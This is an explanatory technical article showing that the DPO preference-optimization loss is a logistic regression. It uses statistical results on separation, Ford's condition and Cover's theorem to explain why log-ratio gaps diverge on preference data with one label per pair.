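# Separation in preference data: what logistic regression statistics says about diverging log-ratios in preference optimization

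## Why is preference optimization a form of logistic regression?

Preference optimization methods adjust a language model using comparisons between possible answers. A person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers have since used DPO or its variants on many widely used models, including Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

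DPO's loss function is the loss of logistic regression, the standard statistical model for outcomes with two possible values. If a logistic regression model can fit every label perfectly, a condition statisticians call separation, its estimates grow without bound. Whether DPO has the same problem depends on how closely it matches logistic regression.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

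A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. It produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, so for a long response it is a large negative number. (All logarithms here are natural.)

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, used in the original DPO experiments, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a human preferred. A strong model now provides the labels for most of the popular datasets instead. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two models from 2025, the developers took the preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

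The usual statistical model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Every item has a score, and the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference of their scores. If r(x,y) is the score, or reward, of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns log-odds into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a score difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt. DPO relies on this property.

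*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the R package BradleyTerry2, includes an example that treats citations between four statistics journals as contests that the cited journal wins. *Communications in Statistics* cited *Biometrika* 730 times, and *Biometrika* cited it back 33 times. The fitted score for *Biometrika* is 2.95 higher, which implies that it wins 95.0% of their contests, compared with 95.7% in the counts. The percentages differ slightly because the same four scores have to fit all six pairings.

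Those scores are maximum likelihood estimates. The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that the model, with those scores, gives to the labels that people actually recorded, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes this probability largest, if a finite one exists. For independent comparisons the likelihood is a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum in which each comparison contributes

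−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) = log(1 + exp(−(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)))).

This is the logistic loss. It is 0.13 when the recorded winner scores 2 higher than the other response, and it would be 2.13 if the annotator had picked the lower-scoring one.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

The method that DPO simplifies, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages after the initial fine-tuning. Developers first train a reward model, a network that outputs r(x,y), by minimizing the logistic loss over preference pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this step as "logistic regression on reward differences". In the second stage they train the language model, now under the name of policy, to produce responses with high reward without moving far from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt the second stage maximizes

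average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses: it is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The positive constant β sets the price of departing from the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this second problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over π, so one can merge them, divide by −β, and look for the policy that minimizes the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses. The quantity to minimize becomes

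KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x), with π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is π_r, the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward. If one response's reward exceeds another's by β, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times as large under π_r as under the reference policy.

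Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every text the model could write. DPO gets around it by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The model then expresses the probability of a human preference through the policy alone, and one can fit the policy directly to the labels by maximum likelihood, without a separate reward model. This substitution loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each class of reward functions that differ only by a shift per prompt contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref).

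Four quantities describe the result. The log-ratio of a response is the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy π_θ divided by its probability under the reference policy. The log-ratio gap h is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

h = log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)).

The margin m = βh is the gap h multiplied by the strength parameter β, and it equals the model's log-odds of the recorded preference. The DPO loss for one pair is log(1 + exp(−m)).

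The loss on each pair depends on four log-probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −51, and after some training the policy gives them −42 and −58. The log-ratios are +3 and −7, so h = 10. With β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, m = βh = 1. The modeled probability of the recorded preference is then 0.73, and the loss is 0.31, down from log 2 = 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and h = 0. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the same log-probabilities give m = 5 and a loss of 0.007. Log-ratios of −2 and −12 would give the same losses, although both responses would then be less likely than under the reference policy.

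Even a modest preference can require a large change in the policy. With β = 0.1, a preference probability of 0.88 requires a margin of 2, and so a gap of h = 20. The odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, although this is a modest change per token when spread over a few hundred tokens.

### The regression inside the loss

In ordinary logistic regression, each observation has a label, 0 or 1, and a list of predictors. The log-odds of a 1 are a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of the predictors, and the weights are the coefficients to estimate. A preference pair seems to fit this scheme badly, because it contains two items and its label only records which one was preferred.

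Epidemiologists used the same structure in matched case-control studies long before language models existed. They pair each patient (the case) with a similar healthy person (the control) and ask which exposures differ. Each pair has its own unknown baseline risk, which drops out when the analysis conditions on exactly one member of the pair being ill. Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies*, write out the resulting likelihood, which is identical to that of a binary logistic regression with the differences between case and control as predictors, no intercept, and a response of 1 for every pair. A pair's baseline risk corresponds to a prompt's log Z(x) in DPO.

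A regression in which every label is 1 can still estimate coefficients, because the signs of the differences carry the information. Swapping the two members of a pair reverses the sign of every predictor and changes the label to 0, but the likelihood stays the same because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Writing the winner first is therefore a convention, which BradleyTerry2 also follows in an example on fights between lizards, where the outcome "is always 1".

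The model must, however, leave out the intercept. In winner-first data, an intercept would add a constant to the winner's score in every comparison, so raising it without limit would fit any dataset perfectly, and we would learn nothing about the items. Legitimate position effects have to enter as differences, like the other predictors. In the R guide's baseball data, the home team gets a coefficient of 0.30, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.35, and the predictor is positive when the winner played at home and negative when it played away. A model of preference data could include a similar term for the response that annotators saw first, but the standard DPO loss does not.

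How exact is the correspondence for DPO? It is complete for a log-linear policy, one in which π_θ(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x,y)) for some fixed list of features φ. The normalizing constants cancel within each pair, and if the reference policy belongs to the same class with parameters θ_ref, the margin is

m = β(θ − θ_ref) · (φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻)).

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) treats DPO and reward modelling together because, with a linear reward, both are logistic regressions on the same feature differences. The coefficient vector is the reward's parameter vector in reward modelling and β(θ − θ_ref) in DPO.

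Real language models are not log-linear in their parameters, so Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use a first-order approximation around the starting parameters θ₀. The predictor for a pair becomes β times the gradient of log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) at θ₀, and the coefficients are the changes in the parameters, θ − θ₀. The regression again has no intercept, nor any fixed offset per pair, because training starts from the reference policy and every margin starts at zero. The approximation is good while the parameters stay near θ₀, so it is weakest when the estimates diverge to infinity.

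Part of the correspondence is exact. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt and its two responses as the input and the preference as a label of +1 or −1. DPO is then logistic prediction for any network, and its loss is always the logistic loss in m. With a neural network, the margins are no longer linear in the parameters, so the loss is not guaranteed to be convex (bowl-shaped, without false minima) in the parameters.

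### When no finite margin is best

The smallest case has one prompt and one pair of responses, labelled once by each of n annotators, k of whom prefer the first response. Let the free margin m be the log-odds in favour of that response. The total loss is k log(1 + exp(−m)) + (n − k) log(1 + exp(m)), and if the annotators disagree, its minimum is at m = log(k/(n − k)). If nine out of ten prefer the first response, the minimum is at m = 2.2, which is a log-ratio gap of 22 at β = 0.1.

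If all n annotators agree, the second term vanishes. The loss is then n log(1 + exp(−m)), which is 0.13n at a margin of 2, 0.0067n at 5 and 0.000045n at 10. Its slope, −nσ(−m), is negative at every finite margin, so the loss keeps falling as m grows and no finite m minimizes it. Because n only multiplies the loss, the maximum likelihood estimate of m is infinite whether there is one vote or a thousand unanimous ones. Changing β rescales h relative to m but cannot make an infinite gap finite. Wills and colleagues state more generally that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted predictor, the loss is smallest when the predictor equals the true log-odds of the preference, which are infinite wherever the preference is certain.

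Rafailov and colleagues say that one advantage of building on the Bradley-Terry model is that DPO inherits statistical guarantees such as consistency (estimates approach the truth as data accumulate), under suitable assumptions on the preference data. They cite *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021), which also studies when a maximum likelihood estimate exists at all, including cases where some winning probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 and many pairs of items are never compared.

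The citation data easily satisfy these conditions, since most pairs of journals have hundreds of contests and both journals in every pair have some wins. Preference datasets for language models usually record only one label per pair, so the preference recorded for such a pair is always unanimous. What happens to the log-ratios and the policy when no finite m minimizes the loss?

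## What is separation, and why does it make estimates infinite?

A unanimous vote on a single pair is the smallest case of separation, which can arise in any logistic regression. With several predictors, the labels can differ, and separation occurs whenever some weighted sum of the predictors sorts them without a mistake. In 1984 Adelin Albert and John Anderson divided all possible data sets into three kinds and proved that finite maximum likelihood estimates exist for only one of them. Thomas Santner and Diane Duffy extended Albert and Anderson's conditions two years later.

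### Complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap

Let observation i have a list of predictors x_i and a label y_i, which is +1 or −1, and let b be the list of coefficients. The model's log-odds for the label +1 are x_i·b, so its log-odds for the label that actually occurred are y_i x_i·b. Writing z_i for y_i x_i, the margin of observation i is

m_i = z_i·b.

The margin is positive if the model favours the recorded label and negative if it favours the other. For a preference pair written winner first, z_i is the pair's own list of predictors.

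The three kinds of data differ in which margins are possible:

- Complete separation: some b gives z_i·b > 0 for every i.
- Quasi-complete separation: no b does that, but some b gives z_i·b ≥ 0 for every i, with strict inequality for at least one.
- Overlap: every b gets at least one label wrong, unless it gives all the observations a margin of zero.

The maximum likelihood estimate exists, meaning that every coefficient is finite, if and only if the data overlap. Candès and Sur (2018) state this theorem in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*.

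A data set is quasi-completely separated when it has one part in which the labels conflict and another that the model can fit perfectly without affecting the first. A tie matters only if no adjustment of b can break it, which happens when the tied observations conflict. Suppose two annotators label the same pair in opposite ways. Their observations are z and −z, and the only way to get neither wrong is to give both a margin of zero. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, classify data on this basis. Their software counts the observations in the conflicting part. The separation is complete if there are none, the data overlap if every observation is in that part, and the separation is quasi-complete otherwise.

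### Why no finite estimate exists

The proof takes a few lines. The loss is L(b) = Σ log(1 + exp(−z_i·b)). Suppose a vector d separates the data, completely or quasi-completely. Start from any b and move a distance t > 0 along d, so that the margin of observation i becomes

z_i·b + t(z_i·d).

No margin falls, because z_i·d is never negative, and at least one margin rises. Since log(1 + exp(−m)) strictly decreases in m, L(b + td) is smaller than L(b). This holds for every b, so no finite b minimizes L.

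Under complete separation, all the margins go to infinity and the loss approaches zero without reaching it. Under quasi-complete separation, the loss approaches a positive limit, which is the smallest loss attainable on the tied observations alone.

When the data overlap, any direction that changes the margins lowers at least one of them, and the loss on that observation eventually grows in proportion to t. The total loss is convex and eventually rises in every such direction, so it has a minimum at a finite b. This minimum is unique if no predictor is a weighted sum of the others.

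The argument for divergence requires only that the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Estimates also diverge on the same data under other losses with this property. Candès and Sur note that the characterization also holds for the probit model, which replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution function.

### A table with an empty cell

The simplest example with a predictor is a two-by-two table. In the example in *Separation*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, none of the 100 people at level 1 of a risk factor has a condition, while 25 of the 75 people at level 2 do. The estimated coefficient is the logarithm of the odds ratio, (25 × 100)/(0 × 50), which is infinite. The separation is quasi-complete. Lowering the intercept and raising the coefficient by the same amount leaves the fit at level 2 unchanged but moves the fitted probability at level 1 closer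 to zero.

The statistical software R nevertheless reports an intercept of −20.57 and a coefficient of 19.87, each with a standard error of 1773. These values are meaningless separately, but their sum, −0.70, is close to the correct log-odds at level 2, log(25/50) = −0.69.

Why about 20? Logistic regression software normally uses Newton's method, which divides the slope of the log-likelihood by its curvature to find the next step. For a group of n people with the same predictors and unanimous labels, the slope at margin m is n(1 − p) and the curvature is np(1 − p), where p = σ(m). The step is therefore

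1/p = 1 + exp(−m).

The number of people cancels out, and after the first few iterations the margin grows by almost exactly 1 each time, so the reported coefficient is roughly the number of iterations. The standard error, 1/√(np(1 − p)), grows by a factor of about 1.65 per iteration. Published examples fit this pattern. Rusch and colleagues use data from an existing survey that asked people whether they had taken a trip to a Texas lake, and R stopped after 15 iterations with a coefficient of 15.98. R stopped after 17 iterations with a coefficient of 18.19 on data from a study of endometrial cancer, which Kosmidis and Schumacher (2020) reanalyse in *Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression*.

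### Six observations and one predictor

For complete separation, take six observations with x = −3, −2 and −1 labelled −1, and x = 1, 2 and 3 labelled +1. The values of z are 3, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so every positive coefficient separates the data. By symmetry the intercept stays at zero. Newton's method, starting from b = 0, gives:

| Iteration | Coefficient | Standard error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
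| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 5.10 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 8.96 | 62.4 | 0.00026 |

The standard error soon grows faster than the coefficient. The coefficient divided by its standard error, which analysts use to test whether an effect differs from zero, falls from 1.4 after two iterations to 0.14 after ten. A predictor that fits every label therefore looks less significant the longer the software runs.

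Swapping the labels at x = −1 and x = 1 is enough to create overlap. The values of z become 3, 2, −1, −1, 2 and 3, and the estimated coefficient is now finite, at 0.73 with a standard error of 0.55.

*A Tutorial on Logistic Regression* (So, 2016) gives the same kind of history for quasi-complete separation, in a data set of ten rows and two predictors. The vector (−4, −2, 1), with entries for the intercept and the two predictors, puts seven observations on the correct side of the boundary and the other three on the boundary itself. After about a dozen iterations, each further iteration changes the three estimates by −0.5, −0.25 and 0.125, almost exactly one eighth of that vector. The loss levels off at 1.85, but the estimated variance of the first predictor's coefficient grows from 1.5 at iteration 5 to 15,493 at iteration 15 and 126 million at iteration 25.

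### Finite answers from software

Most programs stop when the loss changes by less than a set tolerance. On separated data the loss flattens out while the coefficients are still moving, so a program can report convergence at a point that does not maximize the likelihood. According to *Linear programming algorithms for detecting separated data in binary logistic regression models* (Konis, 2007), the fitting procedure tends to break down visibly under complete separation, but under quasi-complete separation it tends to pass the convergence test before showing any sign of trouble.

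Under separation, the coefficient a program reports depends on its stopping rule. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* runs a completely separated eight-row data set through older versions of four programs. SAS gives the separating predictor a coefficient of 4.5 and R gives it 15.3. SPSS prints no estimates, and Stata stops with an error.

Under separation, a finite estimate may not look suspicious. In the Texas survey, everyone who had paid the annual fee at the lake also visited it that year. The fee's coefficient of 15.98 has a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, so an analyst might drop a perfect predictor as irrelevant. When Rusch and colleagues refit the data with a model for the logarithm of the probability instead of the log-odds, the coefficient was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08. Nothing in that table of results looks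 wrong, although R issued warnings while fitting the model.

Stopping early also affects predictions for new cases. Derr (2019), in *Predicting Inside the Dead Zone of Complete Separation in Logistic Regression*, uses a sample in which everyone aged 20 to 40 is still working, everyone aged 60 to 80 has retired, and nobody is between 40 and 60. SAS stops after eight iterations by default, and its fitted curve gives a 48-year-old a 23% probability of being retired. With further iterations, the curve approaches a step at about age 50, and that probability goes to zero. The sample gives no reason to prefer either answer, since any cutoff between 40 and 60 fits it perfectly.

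### Detecting separation by linear programming

Whether a separating vector exists is a question about linear inequalities, so one can answer it without fitting the regression. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints, and fast algorithms for solving such problems have existed for decades. The version that Candès and Sur use is:

maximize Σ z_i·b, subject to z_i·b ≥ 0 for every i and every coefficient between −1 and 1.

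Setting b = 0 always satisfies the constraints and gives a total of zero. If some vector separates the data, shrinking it until its entries lie between −1 and 1 gives a positive total. A positive optimum therefore means separation, complete or quasi-complete, and an optimum of zero means overlap. The limits on the coefficients only keep the total from being infinite. For the six observations above, the optimum is 12, at b = 1. After the label swap, the constraints include both 3b ≥ 0 and −b ≥ 0, so b must be zero.

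Rusch and colleagues instead look for weights u_i, all at least 1, such that Σ u_i z_i = 0. If such weights exist, no vector d can separate the data, because Σ u_i(z_i·d) would have to be both positive and zero. In the overlapping version of the six-point data, a weight of 5 on the two swapped observations and 1 on the others works, since 3 + 2 − 5 − 5 + 2 + 3 = 0. A finite maximum likelihood estimate also provides suitable weights. The slope of the loss is zero at the minimum, so Σ σ(−m_i) z_i = 0. The numbers σ(−m_i) are all positive and can be scaled up until each is at least 1.

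Konis found in simulations that a test of this kind takes about as long as fitting the regression, so programs could run it routinely. Distinguishing quasi-complete from complete separation is harder, because it requires checking whether a margin is exactly zero, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers. Rusch and colleagues' software can use exact fractions to avoid this rounding. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) warns that with very many predictors, the linear program may be too hard for even the most efficient solvers. For a language model, it would have one unknown for every trainable parameter. With that many parameters, however, a simple count can often determine whether the data are separated.

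### How many parameters are enough?

Suppose there are n observations and p parameters, with p at least as large as n, and that the vectors z₁, …, z_n are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then the n equations

z_i·b = 1 for every i

have a solution, and this b separates the data completely. The labels play no part in the argument. Changing a label only reverses the sign of one z_i, which doesn't affect linear independence, so even randomly chosen labels separate. The condition does fail if the same observation appears twice. If its two labels contradict each other, no number of parameters can separate the data completely.

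With fewer parameters than observations, some labellings separate and others don't. Thomas Cover counted them in 1965. If every p of the n predictor vectors are linearly independent, the number of labellings that are completely separable, out of 2ⁿ, is

C(n, p) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose p−1)].

Six distinct points on a line, with an intercept and one slope, have n = 6 and p = 2, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 5) = 12 separable labellings out of 64. Counting by hand gives the same total. A cutoff can go in any of the five gaps between points, with either side positive, which gives 10 labellings, and in the other two all the points have the same label.

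When n = 2p, exactly half of all labellings are separable. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a large-sample approximation for the separable fraction, equivalent to Φ((2p − n)/√n), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The larger n is, the more abruptly this fraction rises as p/n passes one half. With 20 observations, going from 8 parameters to 12 raises it from 18% to 82%. With 1,000 observations, going from 450 to 550 raises it from 0.08% to 99.92%.

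Cover's count describes labels that have nothing to do with the predictors, as if someone had tossed a coin for each. Candès and Sur extended the result to labels that follow a logistic model. They let n and p grow together with p/n approaching a constant κ, take the predictors to be normally distributed, and write γ for the standard deviation of the true log-odds. If neither label is more common overall, and whether or not the model has an intercept, the threshold is

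h(γ) = the minimum over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²].

Here V is the component of z along the direction of the true coefficients, scaled so that the underlying predictor has variance 1, and Z is an independent standard normal variable. The probability that finite estimates exist approaches 1 if κ is below h(γ) and 0 if κ is above it.

With no signal, γ = 0 and V is a standard normal variable. Then tV − Z is symmetric around zero with variance 1 + t², so the average of its squared positive part is (1 + t²)/2. This is smallest at t = 0, which gives a threshold of one half, the same as Cover's. Geometrically, the vectors of n margins produced by different choices of b form a p-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. The data are separated if this subspace contains a point other than the origin where no margin is negative. The region where no margin is negative counts as having n/2 dimensions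 for such intersections, so a random subspace will almost certainly miss it when p is well below n/2 and meet it when p is well above.

A real signal lowers the threshold. At γ = 2, where the true coefficients predict about 78% of the labels correctly, the formula gives a threshold just under 0.35, and the threshold goes to zero as γ goes to infinity. A stronger signal leaves fewer mistakes for the remaining parameters to remove. Unbalanced labels also lower the threshold in a model with an intercept. If 90% of the labels are positive and the predictors carry no information, the threshold is 0.255. In Candès and Sur's simulations of that case with 4,000 observations, finite estimates existed in every trial with κ below 0.24 and in none with κ above 0.28.

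Gradients of a language model are not normally distributed, so these exact thresholds may not apply to preference data. But *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the phase transition to elliptical distributions, which include the normal, and to other models for binary outcomes. The argument for p ≥ n does not depend on any assumption about distributions.

### Separation in a sample and a true probability of 1

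A sample can be separated even when the outcome is not certain in the population. In an example from *Regression and Other Stories* (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2020), none of the 87 African Americans in a 1964 election poll supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. R reported a coefficient of −16.83 with a standard error of 420, although the maximum likelihood estimate is minus infinity. Gelman and colleagues do not believe that the population probability was zero. If 3.4% of African Americans had supported Goldwater, a random sample of 87 would still have contained no supporters about one time in twenty.

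Larger samples often remove this kind of separation. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18% of simulations with 49 observations and no true effect, in 3.4% with 98 observations, and in none with 490. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) describes a study of bowel preparation before colonoscopy. Among the first 4,132 patients, the procedure succeeded for everyone who took one particular purgative of the four. By 5,000 patients, it had failed once in that group, and the estimate was finite. However, in one of the paper's simulated settings, collecting data until separation disappeared took an average of 11.8 times the original sample.

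In other cases the outcome really is certain. For example, if an analyst created the label by applying a cutoff to one of the predictors, no amount of data will produce overlap. The true log-odds are infinite in such cases, so an infinite coefficient is correct.

The sample alone cannot distinguish these situations, but it can rule out some values. *On inference in high-dimensional logistic regression models with separated data* (Lewis and Battey, 2024) shows that an exact analysis of separated data gives half-infinite confidence sets for some coefficients, bounded on only one side. In the one-pair example, the finite limit depends strongly on n. If all n annotators prefer the first response, a one-sided 95% confidence set contains every probability p for which pⁿ is at least 0.05. With one annotator, this includes every p above 0.05, or every margin m above −2.9, so a single label is compatible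 with most people preferring the other response. Ten unanimous annotators raise the lower limit to p = 0.74 and m = 1.1, and a hundred raise it to p = 0.97 and m = 3.5.

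## When is preference data separated?

A diagram of which items beat which others is enough to test whether data consisting only of comparisons is separated, without a linear program. Preference data with one label per pair is almost always separated.

### Ford's condition

Suppose every item has its own Bradley-Terry score and the model has no other parameters. In 1957, Lester Ford proved that finite maximum likelihood scores exist, and are unique up to a common shift, if and only if, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Bong and Rinaldo also credit Ernst Zermelo, who had studied the problem in 1929.

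Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains the two ways the condition can fail. If no item in group A has been compared with an item in group B, nothing in the data relates the scores of one group to those of the other. If the groups have been compared and A won every time, adding the same positive amount to every score in A makes each recorded result between the groups more probable. It leaves the probabilities within each group unchanged, because only differences in score matter. This raises the likelihood whatever the starting scores, so the likelihood has no maximum.

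This second failure is separation, because scoring every item in A as 1 and every item in B as 0 gives a margin of 1 to each comparison between the groups and 0 to the rest. Conversely, if some set of scores separates the data, then no winner scores below its loser and at least one winner, item i, scores strictly above its loser. If A contains every item that scores at least as high as i and B contains the rest, then A won every comparison between the groups, so Ford's condition fails.

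Ford's condition can also be described by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) notes that the condition holds exactly when the arrows form a strongly connected graph, meaning that one can travel from any item to any other along them. Because the directions of the arrows matter, planning comparisons that link all the items is not enough, and Bong and Rinaldo point out that nobody can check the condition until the results are in.

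### Four responses to one prompt

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn the diagram into a procedure that also gives the fitted probabilities. After drawing the arrows, one adds an arrow from i to j wherever a path already leads from i to j. Each pair of items then falls into one of these cases:

- Arrows in both directions: the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
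- An arrow in one direction only: the fitted probability is 1 for the item the arrow leaves.
- No arrow: the probability is arbitrary, meaning that every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

Their first example has four sports teams, which could equally be four responses, a, b, c and d, to the same prompt. Two annotators compare a with b and disagree, two others compare c with d and disagree, and one annotator prefers a to c. The five labels give the arrows a→b, b→a, c→d, d→c and a→c, and the procedure adds a→d, b→c and b→d. The table shows the result for these five labels, for the four left after removing a over c, and for all five plus a label for d over b.

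| Comparison | Five labels | Without a over c | With d over b added |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| d beats c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| a beats c | 1 | arbitrary | 0.67 |
| a beats d | 1 | arbitrary | 0.5 |
| b beats c | 1 | arbitrary | 0.5 |
| b beats d | 1 | arbitrary | 0.33 |

With the original five labels, every response has at least one win and one loss, so the totals don't reveal the separation. Yet in the fit, a and b are infinitely better than c and d because of a single label. Nobody compared b with c, but b beat a once and a beat c once, so the fitted probability that b beats c is 1. The separation is quasi-complete because the labels conflict within each group but not between the groups.

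The added label for d over b completes a cycle, a→c→d→b→a, which makes the graph strongly connected. By symmetry, a and d now have equal scores, as do b and c. The two scores differ by log 2, or 0.69, whereas the difference was infinite before the label was added.

An extra parameter can have the opposite effect. Butler and Whelan add a home advantage to the model for the same five results. The home team won both games between a and b and both between c and d, and a beat c at c's home. Home advantage explains why each of the first two pairs split their games, so the model fits all five results with probability 1 and the separation is complete. In preference data, the counterpart would be an advantage for the response that annotators saw first.

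### Data with one label per pair

Annotators don't compare responses to different prompts, so if every response has a free score, each prompt has a separate graph. In most preference datasets that graph is tiny. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, has four responses to each of 63,967 prompts, scored by GPT-4. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the version usually used for training, which pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three at random. Each prompt's graph then has only one arrow, so the separation is complete.

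Including more of the pairs would not change this. If the labels come from a numerical score for each response, the winner always has the higher score, so the scores separate the data. Even all six pairs per prompt could contain no contradictions or cycles. The same is true when a reward model ranks the responses.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze DPO in the simplest setting, where the n pairs are disjoint (no response appears in more than one pair) and the policy has one free parameter θ for each response. They prove in Proposition 1 that, for any β > 0, the log-ratio gap of every pair goes to infinity as the DPO loss approaches its minimum.

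For the proof, let π_θ(y) be proportional to exp(θ_y). The normalizing constant cancels within each pair, and the gap for pair i is

h_i = θ(y_i⁺) − θ(y_i⁻) − log(π_ref(y_i⁺)/π_ref(y_i⁻)).

Each parameter appears in only one gap, so one can choose the n gaps independently. The total loss is

Σ log(1 + exp(−βh_i)).

Every term is positive and falls towards zero as its h_i grows, so raising every h_i together brings the total arbitrarily close to zero. Because the terms are positive, the total can approach zero only if every term does, which requires every h_i to go to infinity. This holds for any positive β. In the limit, each rejected response has a probability of zero, while the preferred response's probability only has to stay above zero.

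Real language models share their parameters across all responses. Fisch and colleagues argue that assuming one parameter per response is still closer to practice than it seems, because preference data usually has one label per pair, or a few at most, and the policy may have billions of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 110,000 parameters per pair in the training version of UltraFeedback. In Sasaki and Sato's linear approximation, the data is completely separated whenever the pairs' gradient vectors are linearly independent. Linear independence is plausible for distinct pairs with so many parameters, though Fisch and colleagues' proof does not establish it.

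### One pair and a handful of annotators

Disjoint pairs do not affect one another, so a single pair can show how a loss function behaves. In the one-pair example, the loss on n unanimous labels has a gradient of magnitude nσ(−m), which pushes the margin m upwards. To produce a finite estimate, a remedy must add an equal and opposite gradient at some finite m. With one label, the gradient it must balance is 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.0067 at m = 5. With ten labels, these values are ten times as large.

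A few labels can be unanimous even when people's preferences are not. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, shows that when a preference is certain, the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability, however strong the regularization. If only 80% of people prefer one response to another, the observed preference may still easily be 100% in a small sample, and the fitted policy is then the same as if the preference had been certain.

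If the labels are independent, the probability that all n agree is 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ:

| Labels per pair | All agree | All agree on the less popular response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 4% |
| 3 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.00001% |

With one label per pair, the gap diverges for every pair, and for one pair in five it diverges in favour of the response that most people like less. A few more labels per pair would correct most of these reversals, but eliminating unanimous pairs would take many more. If all 63,967 pairs in UltraFeedback had a true preference of 0.8, reducing the expected number of unanimous pairs below one would take 50 labels per pair, or about 3.2 million in total.

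### Why β does not limit the gap

Papers on DPO often describe β as the strength of a KL constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference. This is accurate for the reinforcement learning problem from which DPO is derived. In that problem, a finite reward difference R between two responses gives an optimal gap of h = R/β, so a larger β gives a smaller gap.

The DPO loss no longer contains a KL term, and β appears only as the factor in m = βh. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) states that the loss on a single pair depends on the parameters only through the margin m. The loss has no term, such as a penalty λh², that would grow with the gap h and eventually outweigh the gain in fit.

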